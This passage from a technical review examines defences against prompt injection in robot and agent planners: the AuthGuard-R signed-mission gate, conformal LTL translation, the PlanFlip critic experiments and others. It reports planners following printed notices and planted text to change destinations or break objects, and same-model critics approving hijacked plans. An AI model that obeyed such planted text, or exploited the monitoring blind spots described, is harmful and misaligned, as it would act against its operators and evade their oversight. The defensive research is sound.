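| Behaviour | Never enter | Never enter at night |
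|---|---|---|
| Stays in the corridor day and night | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Enters the laboratory at midnight | Broken | Broken |
| Enters the laboratory at noon | Broken | Satisfied |

A tester can detect the change only by trying a daytime visit, which breaks only one of the formulas. Both formulas accept every example of good behaviour, and a midnight visit breaks both.

The same problem arises when programs learn LTL formulas from examples. The survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) calls learning from good examples alone ill-posed, because the formula "true", which permits everything, fits them all. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) deals with this by limiting the formula's length and choosing, from the formulas that fit the examples, one with no stricter alternative. Given the two laboratory formulas, such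 a method would reject the weaker one.

A few examples can sometimes identify a formula uniquely if they include the right bad ones. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) gives a case that needs only one good example and two bad ones. The formula requires p to be true at the first two steps. In the good example, p is true at both steps, and in each bad example it is false at one of them. The result covers only formulas built from "next" and "and". Whether a finite set of examples is enough depends on which operators the formulas may use.

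RoboGuard's formulas refer only to the robot's actions, so they could not mention night, but they could still be weakened in a similar way. For doorways and roads, the root-of-trust model writes constraints of the form G (goto(x) → F ¬goto(x)), which require a robot that goes there to leave eventually. If a false label made the laboratory look like a corridor, the model might use this form instead of a ban. The new constraint would still allow every plan that avoids the laboratory, but it would also allow the robot to go in and come out again.

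Automatic checks on the formula don't help much either. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks the syntax of generated formulas and looks for conflicts between them. Weakening a rule can't create a conflict, so these checks would miss it. Andresel and colleagues say that nobody can fully check in practice whether a formula has the intended meaning, because there is no authoritative translation to compare it with.

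### Statistical guarantees for translation

Two recent systems limit how often a translation into temporal logic is wrong. Both use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a confidence threshold from examples with known answers. If new cases come from the same source as those examples, the threshold keeps the error rate below a level the user chooses.

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, have a language model build the formula one symbol at a time. At each step they ask GPT-4o for the next symbol ten times, discard invalid replies and merge synonyms. The frequency of each answer then serves as a measure of confidence. Every answer above the threshold stays in the running:

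- If one answer remains, the system uses it.
- If several remain, the system asks a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps only the answers that both models support.
- If there are still several, the user chooses.
- If none remains, or the user sees that none is right, the translation stops.

The researchers set the threshold using calibration tasks with known formulas. For each task, they find the lowest frequency that either model gave to a correct symbol at any step. The task's score is 1 minus that frequency. With 200 tasks and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 191st smallest score. If the threshold were 0.7, the system would keep any answer that made up at least 30% of the valid replies.

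Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that at least 95% of new translations will then be correct on average, if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and the user picks the right answer when asked. In tests that met these conditions, the system came very close to its targets. On unfamiliar tasks, such as relaying messages or greeting visitors, its success rate fell well below those targets.

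| Target | Success on familiar kinds of task | Success on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 79.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 80.5% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 84.5% |

In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) decide whether to accept or withhold a finished formula from any translator. They score the formula by combining how well its English back-translation matches the instruction with how often five repeated translations agree. They set the threshold so that the probability of a formula being both wrong and accepted stays within a chosen limit, such as 10% of all instructions.

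This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the error budget is a share of all instructions, including those for which the system withholds a formula. In signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with exact time limits, the system accepted 34.7% of instructions at the 10% budget, so up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong without exceeding the budget (10 ÷ 34.7). For LTL, the system withheld every formula at that budget. The translator, GPT-5.2, gave the wrong formula for at least half of the instructions by the benchmark's standard, partly because 114 of the benchmark's instructions come with conflicting reference answers.

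The proof assumes that new instructions and calibration instructions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. Wang and colleagues add a filter that rejects instructions unlike those seen before, but they note that no such filter can detect every change. When they tested the system on instructions easier or harder than those used for calibration, the rate of accepted errors reached 15.1%, above the 10% limit. The filter brought the rate within the limit in most of these tests but made no difference in the worst one, which applied a threshold calibrated on the hardest instructions to moderately difficult ones.

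No attacker caused those shifts. An attacker chooses the input deliberately, so it is not a random sample. A system that is right 95% of the time may still fail on 50 tasks in every 1,000, and an attacker who finds a wording that causes one of those failures can use it repeatedly. The attacker can also imitate the style of the calibration examples, which would help the text pass the filter. Adding known attacks to the calibration set would help only until someone devised a new one.

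The guarantees would not cover some attacks even if the assumption held, because both systems define a correct formula as one that is faithful to the text. If the instruction already includes the planted sentence about the laboratory at night, the weak formula counts as the correct translation.

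## A delivery robot sent to the wrong room: AuthGuard-R

RoboGuard checks whether a robot's plan is safe, but a safe plan can still carry out a task that nobody requested. *AuthGuard-R* describes a defence against this, a program that compares each action with a mission record the operator has signed. In early trials, the program blocked every unauthorised action that the planner proposed. The trials were small and did not test whether an attacker could corrupt the record before the operator signed it.

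### A safe route to the wrong station

In the paper's main example, which is fictional, a hospital operator asks a robot to carry a package of medicine from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The robot may use the public corridor and its obstacle sensors, but it may not enter private offices, record video, swap the package or deliver to another station. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The language model that plans the robot's actions treats the notice as an update and writes a new plan that ends at Station 103.

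The notice could be genuine, out of date or planted. In each case, the new route involves no collision, speeding or dangerous handling, so a safety check passes it. The check is working correctly, because taking medicine to Station 103 is not dangerous in itself, and an operator might want that on another day. The plan is wrong only because this operator chose a different destination, and general safety rules don't record that choice.

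Authorisation is therefore a separate test. For each mission, the paper defines the set of actions that the robot is authorised to take in a given state at a given time. An attack succeeds if the robot can carry out the plan, every action passes the safety check, and at least one action is outside the authorised set. Besides changing the destination, an attacker could make the robot pick up a different object, enter an extra room or switch on a camera it does not need.

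Models have accepted such notices in tests with printed notes. For *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed notes on a table with three coloured baskets, then asked models that accept images to plan where a robot arm should put a piece of fruit. Across 20 different notes, the attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The note most like the hospital notice falsely said that the correct basket was out of use. It worked 89% of the time on GPT-4o, 82% on Gemini and 3% on Qwen.

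In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its reasoning, so it had read the note and decided to comply. The models only wrote plans, and no robot carried them out. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used printed signs to misdirect a real robotic vehicle and succeeded at least 87% of the time.

### The signed mission record

AuthGuard-R keeps untrusted text from deciding what a robot's task is, an idea that some software agents also use. It works in six steps.

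1. A program called the mission compiler turns the operator's request into a structured record. This is the extraction step, and a language model may propose the contents. The record names the robot and lists the permitted actions, objects, regions, numerical limits and expiry time. If the request is ambiguous, for example about which office the operator means, the system asks.
2. The operator reviews the record and confirms it, and the system signs it with the operator's secret key. Any later change to the record makes the signature invalid.
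3. The planner reads the task, along with whatever the robot sees, hears or retrieves, and proposes an action.
4. Another program converts the action to a standard format and labels each value with its source. If a value is missing or ambiguous, the system rejects the action or asks for clarification.
5. The authorisation gate, which is ordinary code and not a language model, checks that the signature is valid, the mission is still active and the robot is the right one. It then compares the action with the record.
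6. The robot acts only if a separate safety check also accepts the action.

Each field of the record has a list of sources that may set it. A typical policy looks like this:

| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or change ordinary mission fields |
| Authorised supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted sensors | Update the robot's state, such as its position or a nearby obstacle |
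| Text seen by the camera | Describe the surroundings, but change no mission field |
| Speech near the robot | Serve as an untrusted observation |
| Retrieved document | Inform the planner, unless someone authenticates it separately |
| Language model | Propose actions |

In the hospital, a notice about a blocked corridor could help the planner choose another permitted route, but the notice about Station 101 can't change the destination. When the planner proposes a delivery to Station 103, the gate finds Station 101 in the record and rejects the action, even if the model describes the change as an update. The robot can then stop or ask the operator. With the source label, the log can show that the new destination came from camera text.

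A simpler defence is to hide all text from the planner. When Samarakoon and colleagues covered the text in their photographs, no attack succeeded on any of the three models, and the models still sorted the fruit correctly. But the researchers warn that hiding text could impair robots that need to read labels, including those on medicines. With source lists, a robot can still read labels without following instructions written on them.

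The paper proves that an attacker who fully controls the planner can get an unauthorised action past the gate only by forging a signature or finding two records with the same hash (a short code computed from a record's contents). Both are practically impossible with modern cryptography. The proof assumes that the gate's code is correct and that the gate has accurate information about the robot. If the positioning system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the gate may approve a delivery to the wrong place.

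That assumption matters because a source label shows where a value came from, not whether it is true. Liu and colleagues gave a real humanoid robot a false description of its surroundings, which led it to leave its route and walk towards a computer, although its instructions had not changed. AuthGuard-R would catch such a detour if its own position data were accurate, but not if it relied on the same false description.

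### What the trials tested

The researchers first tested the gate without a language model. They wrote 11 unauthorised but physically safe actions and seven legitimate ones. A safety check alone accepted all 18, which was certain given how they had chosen the actions. With the gate added, the system rejected all the unauthorised actions and accepted all the legitimate ones.

They then ran 240 trials with two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. Injected text, meant to cause one of six kinds of change, arrived through an untrusted channel such as a printed note or an audio transcript. In half the trials, the text followed a fixed template that became more forceful over up to three rounds. In the other half, a second copy of the model rewrote the text after seeing the planner's reply. The table shows how many times out of ten the planner proposed the unauthorised action.

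| Change the attacker wanted | Claude, fixed text | Claude, rewritten text | Qwen, fixed text | Qwen, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different goal, such as a new destination | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| A different object | 10 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| A region outside the mission | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| A tool or sensor outside the mission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A value above the mission's limit | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
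| Outside text accepted as an official update | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Total out of 60 | 11 | 12 | 50 | 36 |

The planners followed the injected change in 109 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 actions. In the other 131 trials, no unauthorised action reached the gate, so the researchers do not count those trials as successes for the gate.

Claude resisted most attempts to change the goal but often accepted a different object, and these object changes account for 17 of its 23 failures. Qwen followed nearly everything except requests to use an extra tool or sensor. Rewriting the text made little difference with Claude and made the attack less successful with Qwen. A hospital that relied on the planner to reject such changes would therefore get very different protection depending on the model, whereas the gate applies the same comparison to both.

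The 109 rejections are weaker evidence than they appear, because the gate is ordinary code and ten attempts to substitute the same object test much the same line ten times. The trials show that the gate catches the five kinds of change the planners proposed. The evidence that it lets legitimate work through comes from only seven handwritten actions.

The paper calls these results preliminary. The trials checked proposed actions and did not involve a moving robot, even in simulation. Tests in a simulator, tests with ROS 2 (a widely used set of robot software) and a full comparison with RoboGuard are still to come. Both planners are small models, and neither is recent.

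### A valid signature on a wrong record

A signature proves that the holder of the operator's key approved the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the mission compiler extracted the record correctly. If the false closure notice were in the delivery paperwork and the compiler read it before the operator signed, the record might name Station 103. If the operator missed the change, the gate would approve the wrong delivery and reject the right one. The paper treats the compiler as trusted, so its trials do not include this attack.

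One accidental error did show the problem. The record for one mission omitted the condition that the robot could return to base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, so the gate accepted an action that the researchers had meant to prohibit. When they added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it.

The researchers accept the objection. Their proofs cover only whether the gate enforces the record, and they say any deployment also needs careful review by the operator. Evidence on how well people review formal records is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of temporal logic rules would keep a simulated agent safe and let it complete its task. Participants were right 45% of the time on average and tended to approve invalid rules.

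A mission record is much easier to read than temporal logic. An operator who asked for Station 101 could quickly spot "103", but would find it harder to notice an error in something they had not specified, such as a package number that the compiler took from the paperwork.

The operator's view must also match what the gate enforces. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) studied approvals for software agents. In one of their examples, a compromised agent emails a report to the user's boss and secretly copies in the attacker. When 15 language models acted as approvers, all of them approved the email after seeing the agent's own description, and all refused it after seeing a card that trusted code had generated from the email's actual recipients.

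With the card, the models caught 98% of all the attacks in this test, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the result does not show how well an operator would do. But it suggests that a hospital's approval screen should display the record's own fields, not a language model's summary of them. Similarly, European payment rules require that the payer see the amount and the payee, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes.

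### Signing without reading

Operators may also sign out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take some other action. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

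Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most such requests with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Users do reject 39% of the plans the coding agent presents for approval. An AuthGuard-R record resembles a plan more than a single command, and the operator signs it once per mission, so it may get more attention. An operator who signs dozens of similar records in a shift could still stop reading them.

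The paper proposes keeping the display short, highlighting permissions that create a privacy or physical risk, and requiring more signatures for high-risk actions. These measures would do little to expose a wrong nurse station, because a delivery there looks routine. The screen could instead highlight any value that came from a document rather than the operator's request, but the researchers did not test this.

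### When the station really is closed

To be useful, the robot has to respond to real closures. In AuthGuard-R, an operator who learns that Station 101 is closed signs a new version of the record, which replaces the old one. The operator can also approve alternatives in advance, such as either of two corridors. The researchers plan to test pairs of cases in which the same change arrives once as a notice and once as a signed update. The gate should reject the notice and accept the update.

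This takes time, and somebody has to be available to sign. An attacker could also delay the medicine, because a false notice may still make the robot stop and ask. The paper acknowledges that the gate does not prevent attacks that only keep the robot from working.

Another approach is to let a model judge each sign. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that a car obeying a right-turn sign may avoid a roadblock or drive off a cliff, depending on where the sign is. None of the seven models they tested reliably followed helpful signs while ignoring misleading ones. Their defence uses one model to extract the text and another to decide whether to follow the sign or the user's instruction. With it, six of the seven models followed at least 90% of helpful signs and at most 3.3% of misleading ones. The seventh followed only 38% of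 the helpful signs.

This method can respond to a real hazard without waiting for an operator, but it depends on visible differences between good and bad signs. Chang and colleagues include a notice that a microwave is out of use among their helpful signs. An attacker could put the same notice on a working microwave, and the judging model might be unable to tell the difference from the image. The hospital notice poses the same problem, which is a good reason to leave the destination to the operator and use a model's judgement for matters such as obstacles.

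### Injection in teams of robots

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, measured both whether robots obey injected text and how that text affects the user's task. They ran 252 trials in a simulated kitchen with one to three robots, all controlled by GPT-4o-mini. The robots had jobs such as putting food in the fridge. In most trials, the attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg.

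Direct injections put text in the task instruction, as would happen if someone tampered with a task queue. Indirect injections put it in what a robot observed, such as a printed notice. The researchers added the observed text to the robot's input themselves, so the attack would probably succeed less often against a robot that had to read a real notice.

They used four main measures:

- success rate: the share of runs in which the robots completed the whole task
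- transport rate: the fraction of the task's items that they completed
- attempt rate: the fraction of the attacker's actions that they attempted
- attack success rate: the fraction of the attacker's actions that they completed

The last two were almost identical, so the simulator rarely stopped an action that the model had chosen. When given a bare command, the robot completed 50% of the attacker's actions by the direct route and 20% by the indirect route. When the same request was presented as a warning about contaminated objects, it completed 60% and 70%. The direct route was therefore more effective for a plain command, but it lost that advantage when the request included a plausible reason.

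The researchers also sorted each run by its outcome. These are the results of the first 80 attacks, all on a single robot:

| Outcome | Attacker's goal | User's task | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | Achieved, at least in part | Failed | 55% |
| Both completed | Achieved, at least in part | Completed | 12.5% |
| Denial of service | Not achieved | Failed | 25% |
| Injection resisted | Not achieved | Completed | 7.5% |

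A monitor that checks only whether the robot finished its task would miss the runs in which it also completed the attacker's. A gate like AuthGuard-R's should reject the extra actions, since a mission to put food away would not include breaking a mug. It would not help with denial of service, because a robot that does nothing useful may never propose an unauthorised action. The attack most like the hospital notice used a false report that the fridge was faulty and the food should go elsewhere. In nine of ten runs, the robot neither put the food where the attacker wanted nor completed its own task.

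With two robots, the injected text could also affect a robot that had not observed it. When only the first robot saw the false warning, the second carried out at least one of the attacker's actions in all five runs. When only the second robot saw it, the first was never affected. The system sent both robots' observations to the model in a single prompt. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of those observations, because the model chose the first robot's action before it considered what the second had observed.

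Choosing each robot's action in a separate call to the model reduced this spread. In new tests, the attack affected the second robot in three of five runs with a shared call and in none of five with separate calls. The first robot still followed the text it had seen. The researchers then wrote a warning that presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food. It reached the second robot through the team's shared memory and led it to break the egg in one of five runs, after it had finished its own task. These rates are rough because the tests used five runs per condition, one small model and one kitchen. Even without an attack, a single robot completed the easiest task only 70% of the time.

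## A planner checked by a copy of itself: the PlanFlip experiments

AuthGuard-R checks a robot's actions with ordinary code. Many software agents instead have one copy of a language model write a plan and another copy review it. Wang (2026) tested this arrangement in *PlanFlip* by putting an attacker's text in the planner's input. For two of the nine models tested, the attacks changed the plans and the reviewing copy almost never objected. Wang concludes that the reviewer should be a different model and that more capable models are easier to attack, but the paper's figures only weakly support either conclusion.

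### The system and the attacks

The system uses one model as planner, executor and critic. The planner turns the user's goal into an ordered list of steps, and the executor carries them out. The critic compares the goal with the plan and the results, then classifies the plan as aligned with the goal, drifted from it or unsafe. The plan is ordinary prose and there is no solver, so the experiments test how injected text changes a list of steps, not a formal specification.

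The attacker's text reaches the planner disguised as a retrieved document or a tool's output. Wang tested four kinds of change:

- Goal: the text misstates what the user wants, which is an objective edit.
- Priorities: the text demands an extra step before all the others, which is a constraint edit.
- Facts: the text supplies false background information, which is a data edit.
- Role: the text gives the planner a different job with different limits, which can change both the objective and the constraints.

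None of the planted texts used the stock phrases of prompt injection, and a keyword filter caught none of them.

### How far one change spreads

Suppose a travel agent's planner writes four steps: find flights, choose a hotel, check the total against the budget and write an itinerary. An attacker's text can change all four steps if it reaches the planner before the planner writes them, but text that arrives in a tool result during the hotel step leaves the other three instructions unchanged.

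Wang measures spread as the fraction of steps that differ from the clean plan. By this measure, a false tool result can affect at most one of the four steps here, while a false statement to the planner can affect all four. But the measure counts only changes to the instructions. A false hotel price would also distort the budget check and the itinerary, much as one wrong coefficient can change every order in a purchasing plan. If an agent revises its plan after each tool result, one false result could change all the remaining steps.

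The experiments use a slightly different measure, StepShift, which the paper treats as equivalent. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one plan into the other, divided by the length of the longer plan. If the attacker adds one step at the start of the travel plan, every original step moves down a place, so a comparison by position gives a spread of 1. StepShift counts one insertion and divides it by the longer plan's five steps, giving 0.2. Neither measure accounts for how much harm a changed step does.

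In *FlowSteer*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured spread by its effect on the final output. Their attacker writes part of the user's prompt, and their planner, running on GPT-4o-mini, divides the task among several agents. They disturbed one subtask at a time to find which most influenced the final answer, then wrote false arguments aimed at the most and least influential subtasks.

| Target of the false argument | Plan frozen | Planner free to write a new plan |
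|---|---|---|
| Most influential subtask | 27.8% | 21.3% |
| Least influential subtask | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Most influential, with persuasive wording | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Least influential, with persuasive wording | 53.7% | 60.2% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the final output matched the attacker's aim. The choice of subtask helped the attacker when the plan was frozen, but not when the planner could respond to the attack by reorganising the work. Persuasive wording mattered more in both conditions. Even with persuasive wording, a false argument in the planner's input failed to produce the output the attacker wanted in about two runs in five.

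An attacker may also be able to edit a plan after the planner has written it. In *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), a web agent with a separate planner resisted crude additions to its stored plan but accepted steps that seemed plausible for the user's task.

### Nine models and 3,479 runs

Wang used four tasks: a financial report, medical information, help with code and a travel plan. Each model did each task with each of the four attacks and with no attack, in 3,479 total runs with simulated tools. The table averages the results over the tasks and attacks. Plan difference is StepShift, measured against the same model's clean plan.

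| Model | Critic objected to attacked plans | Critic objected to clean plans | Plan difference, attacked | Plan difference, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 18% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Plus | 57% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42% | 2% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Grok-3 | 41% | 7% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| o1 | 38% | 0% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 31% | 7% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 2% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
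| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The figures for clean plans are in the paper's appendix, and the main text never compares them with those for attacked plans. They matter because a model can write different plans for the same goal without any attack. On the financial report, two clean plans by o1 differed by 0.54 on average, about as much as its attacked plans did across all tasks.

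For GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, attacked plans differed from clean plans far more than clean plans differed from each other, yet the critic approved nearly all the attacked plans. Wang calls this a "correlated-agent blind spot". To check that the plans had moved away from the goal and not just changed in wording, Wang had DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B score them from 0 (off-goal) to 1 (fully aligned). Clean plans scored 1.00, while attacked plans that the critic had approved averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. The critic therefore missed real changes, though most of these plans still served much of the user's goal.

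### When a high score means a better critic

The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of attacked plans that the critic rejects. This is nearly the reverse of what an attacker wants, because the paper's formal statement of the attacker's aim requires the critic to report that the plan is aligned. A rate of zero could mean that the planner resisted every attack or that the critic missed them all.

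The claim that capability increases vulnerability is based on GPT-5 having the highest rate, 68%. But GPT-5's attacked plans differed from its clean ones about as much as GPT-4o's did. The main difference between the two models is that GPT-5's critic often objected, while GPT-4o's hardly ever did. GPT-5's clean plans also varied a lot, so the attacks raised its plan difference by only 0.20, compared with 0.53 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.61 for Llama-4-Maverick. By this rough measure, GPT-5's planner was among the least affected.

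GPT-5's critic also objected to 18% of clean plans and 52% of clean travel plans. With the false alarms subtracted, GPT-5 is at about 50%, no longer ahead of Qwen-Plus at 57%.

The same definition distorts the results of a test in which Wang removed the critic. The reported attack success rate rose to 100% for every model, and Wang takes this as evidence that the critic filters out many attacks. But without a critic there are no verdicts to count, so the 100% seems to be an assumption. With the critic restored, GPT-4o's rate fell to 4%, which means the critic objected to 4% of the attacked plans, not that it stopped 96% of them.

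Other studies suggest that more capable models are neither reliably easier nor reliably harder to attack. Across the 13 models in the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a weak tendency for attacks to succeed less often on more capable models (a correlation of −0.31), which could easily be chance. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini. *INFUSE*, by contrast, found GPT-5 easier to attack than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

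### A score of exactly zero

Wang attributes DeepSeek-R1's zeros to its step-by-step reasoning before it answers, which might let it reject text that conflicts with the goal. But o1's plans changed even though it also reasons before answering.

R1's plan difference was also exactly zero in every clean run, even though the planner chose its words with some randomness and every other model's clean plans varied. R1 might have written the same plan every time, or the software might have failed to read R1's answers and recorded an empty plan or the same default plan each time. Plans recorded that way would match perfectly with or without an attack.

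One of the paper's defences compares each plan with one from a different model. It flagged 100% of R1's plans, which is a further reason for suspicion. If R1 had resisted every attack and written good plans, all of those flags would be false alarms. Empty plans would also explain the flags, since an empty plan is as different as possible from any real one. The paper shows no R1 plan that would settle the question.

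CAISI, the part of the US government's NIST that tests AI models, found R1 vulnerable to malicious instructions. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four US models, including GPT-5. Agents running on R1-0528, an updated R1 and the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those on US frontier models. The test differs from Wang's because the agents carried out actions directly, but it makes it hard to believe that R1 fully resists planted text. In a later assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of attack than other open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but fewer than closed US ones.

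### Does sharing a model cause the blind spot?

Wang attributes the blind spot to the planner and the critic having the same parameters, so that the injected text biases both at once. But injected text changes a model's input, not its parameters, and by the paper's definition the critic reads the goal, the plan and the results, but never the injected text itself. Shared parameters could still plausibly contribute in a weaker way, because a model that finds a bad step reasonable when it writes a plan may also find it reasonable when it reviews one.

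Two of the paper's results count against even this version for Llama-3.3-70B. The paper says that neither outside judge shared a model with the attacked systems, but one judge was Llama-3.3-70B. As a judge, it gave lower scores to attacked plans from its own system, even though it had approved those plans as the critic. In another test, Llama reviewed its own plans with a different prompt and flagged an average of 64% of the attacked ones, although the main text gives the figure as zero. GPT-4o flagged only about 4% in the same test. The prompt's wording therefore seems to explain much of Llama's failure to flag attacked plans, but perhaps little of GPT-4o's.

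Wang didn't run a direct test, which would keep the critic's prompt and change only the model. The outside judges also received a different prompt, so their lower scores can't be attributed to the change of model alone.

Where the plan appears in the conversation may also matter. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes and emails. The action appeared either in a new conversation, as material from the user, or in the model's own earlier reply. The models rated the same action more leniently when it appeared as their own. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that had followed a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 when asked as a follow-up to its own action.

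Telling the model that it had written the action made little difference, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The bias was strongest when the model had generated the action itself during the same exchange. Running the critic in a new conversation, with the plan presented as the user's material, would avoid this bias without a second model.

### Two defences and their missing false alarms

The paper's first defence, GoalAnchorCheck, uses the planner's own model to score how closely each step matches the original goal, from 0 to 1. It flags the plan if the average is below 0.4. Averaging makes it easy to hide one bad step. If four steps score 0.9 and a fifth scores 0, the average is 0.72 and the plan passes.

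The other defence, CrossAgentConsensus, has a model from a different family write its own plan for the goal. It flags the original plan if the two plans differ by more than 0.4 on the StepShift scale. The table shows how often each check flagged attacked plans, averaged over the eight models other than R1.

| Kind of change | Built-in critic | GoalAnchorCheck | CrossAgentConsensus |
|---|---|---|---|
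| Goal | 54% | 63% | 79% |
| Priorities | 43% | 78% | 89% |
| Facts | 13% | 27% | 87% |
| Role | 29% | 39% | 82% |

False facts were the hardest change for the critic and for GoalAnchorCheck to catch, probably because each step can still look relevant to the goal.

The paper doesn't report how often either check flags clean plans, so CrossAgentConsensus may be less effective than it appears. A check that flagged every plan would have a detection rate of 100%. Clean plans by GPT-5 differ from each other by 0.35 on average, and those by o1 differ by 0.40, right at the threshold. Plans by two different models would probably differ more, so many of the flags may have nothing to do with an attack.

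Wang also reports that the two checks together beat three older defences in 15 of 16 comparisons, but the detailed results show 11 wins, two ties and three losses. Four of the wins come from R1, where there was no successful attack to detect, according to the paper.

*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck, a Meta tool that checks an agent's reasoning for signs that it has strayed from the user's task, caught 83% of attacks in a private dataset and raised false alarms in 2.5% of harmless cases.

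In *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026), a separate planner uses only the user's request to list the permitted actions, and the defence compares the agent's actions with that list. Blocking every action that did not match exactly caused false alarms in 27% of one group of tests and 38% of another. Many came from trivial differences in format, such as an underscore in a date. When a language model reviewed the mismatches that used a permitted tool, the false alarms fell to about 1% and 3%.

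Attack success fell from 72.8% to zero with either version. These attacks tried to make the agent use a tool that the user's task did not need, which is the easier kind to detect.

### What a second model adds

The reference planner in CrossAgentConsensus is a different model from the attacked planner, and it never reads the attacker's text. Wang credits the change of model for the detections and calls diversity a security prerequisite, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Gong and Deng's defence worked with DeepSeek-V3.2 as both the agent and the reference planner, so keeping the planted text away from the reference planner was enough without a second model.

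That option is available only when the user's request contains everything needed to write the plan. If the planner has to read the documents, a second planner has to read them too, and how much the second planner helps depends on how often the same text misleads both.

Attacks often transfer between models, which reduces how many a comparison of two models' plans can expose. Suppose an attack changes the first model's plan in 20 runs out of 100 and would change the second model's plan equally often. If these failures were independent, both plans would change in only four runs, and a comparison could expose the other 16 runs in which the first model's plan changed. At a transfer rate of 60%, within the range for the strongest attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, both plans would change in 12 of the 20 runs, so the comparison could expose only eight. Two misled models might still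 write different plans, but their plans will tend to agree if both adopt the attacker's goal.

The choice of second model therefore matters. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weak model in that competition, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a more robust second model could expose many attacks on a weak planner. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier competition, also found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. But an attacker who knows about both models can look for text that works on the more robust one, since such text usually works on the weaker one too.

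Models also share ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more, which supports Wang's advice, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. As two models improve, they will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

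In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), automated graders from different vendors also tended to make errors on the same items. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that comparing two models cannot reveal a shared error that is consistent with everything else they say, because there is no contradiction to find.

A false statement in a document can produce such an agreement. In the purchasing example, two models from different developers could both read supplier B's quotation, accept the $3 surcharge and write 53 as the price of a tonne from supplier A. Both would have extracted the text correctly, and comparing their specifications would show no difference.

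## Rules extracted from company documents: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

PlanFlip's critic was a language model, but Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks leave the final judgement to a solver. They compare a chatbot's answers with logical rules that a language model has extracted from a company document, such as a staff handbook. The solver applies every rule exactly, including any false rule that an attacker has slipped into the document.

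Automated Reasoning checks are part of Bedrock, a service for building applications with AI models from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. AWS announced their general release in August 2025 in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, which uses a mortgage-approval policy as its example. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, which An, Bayless and colleagues have since revised.

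### From a leave rule to a verdict

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses this rule as an example: an employee who is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave. A language model defines a variable for each idea, with a description in English, and writes the rule as a formula:

(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)

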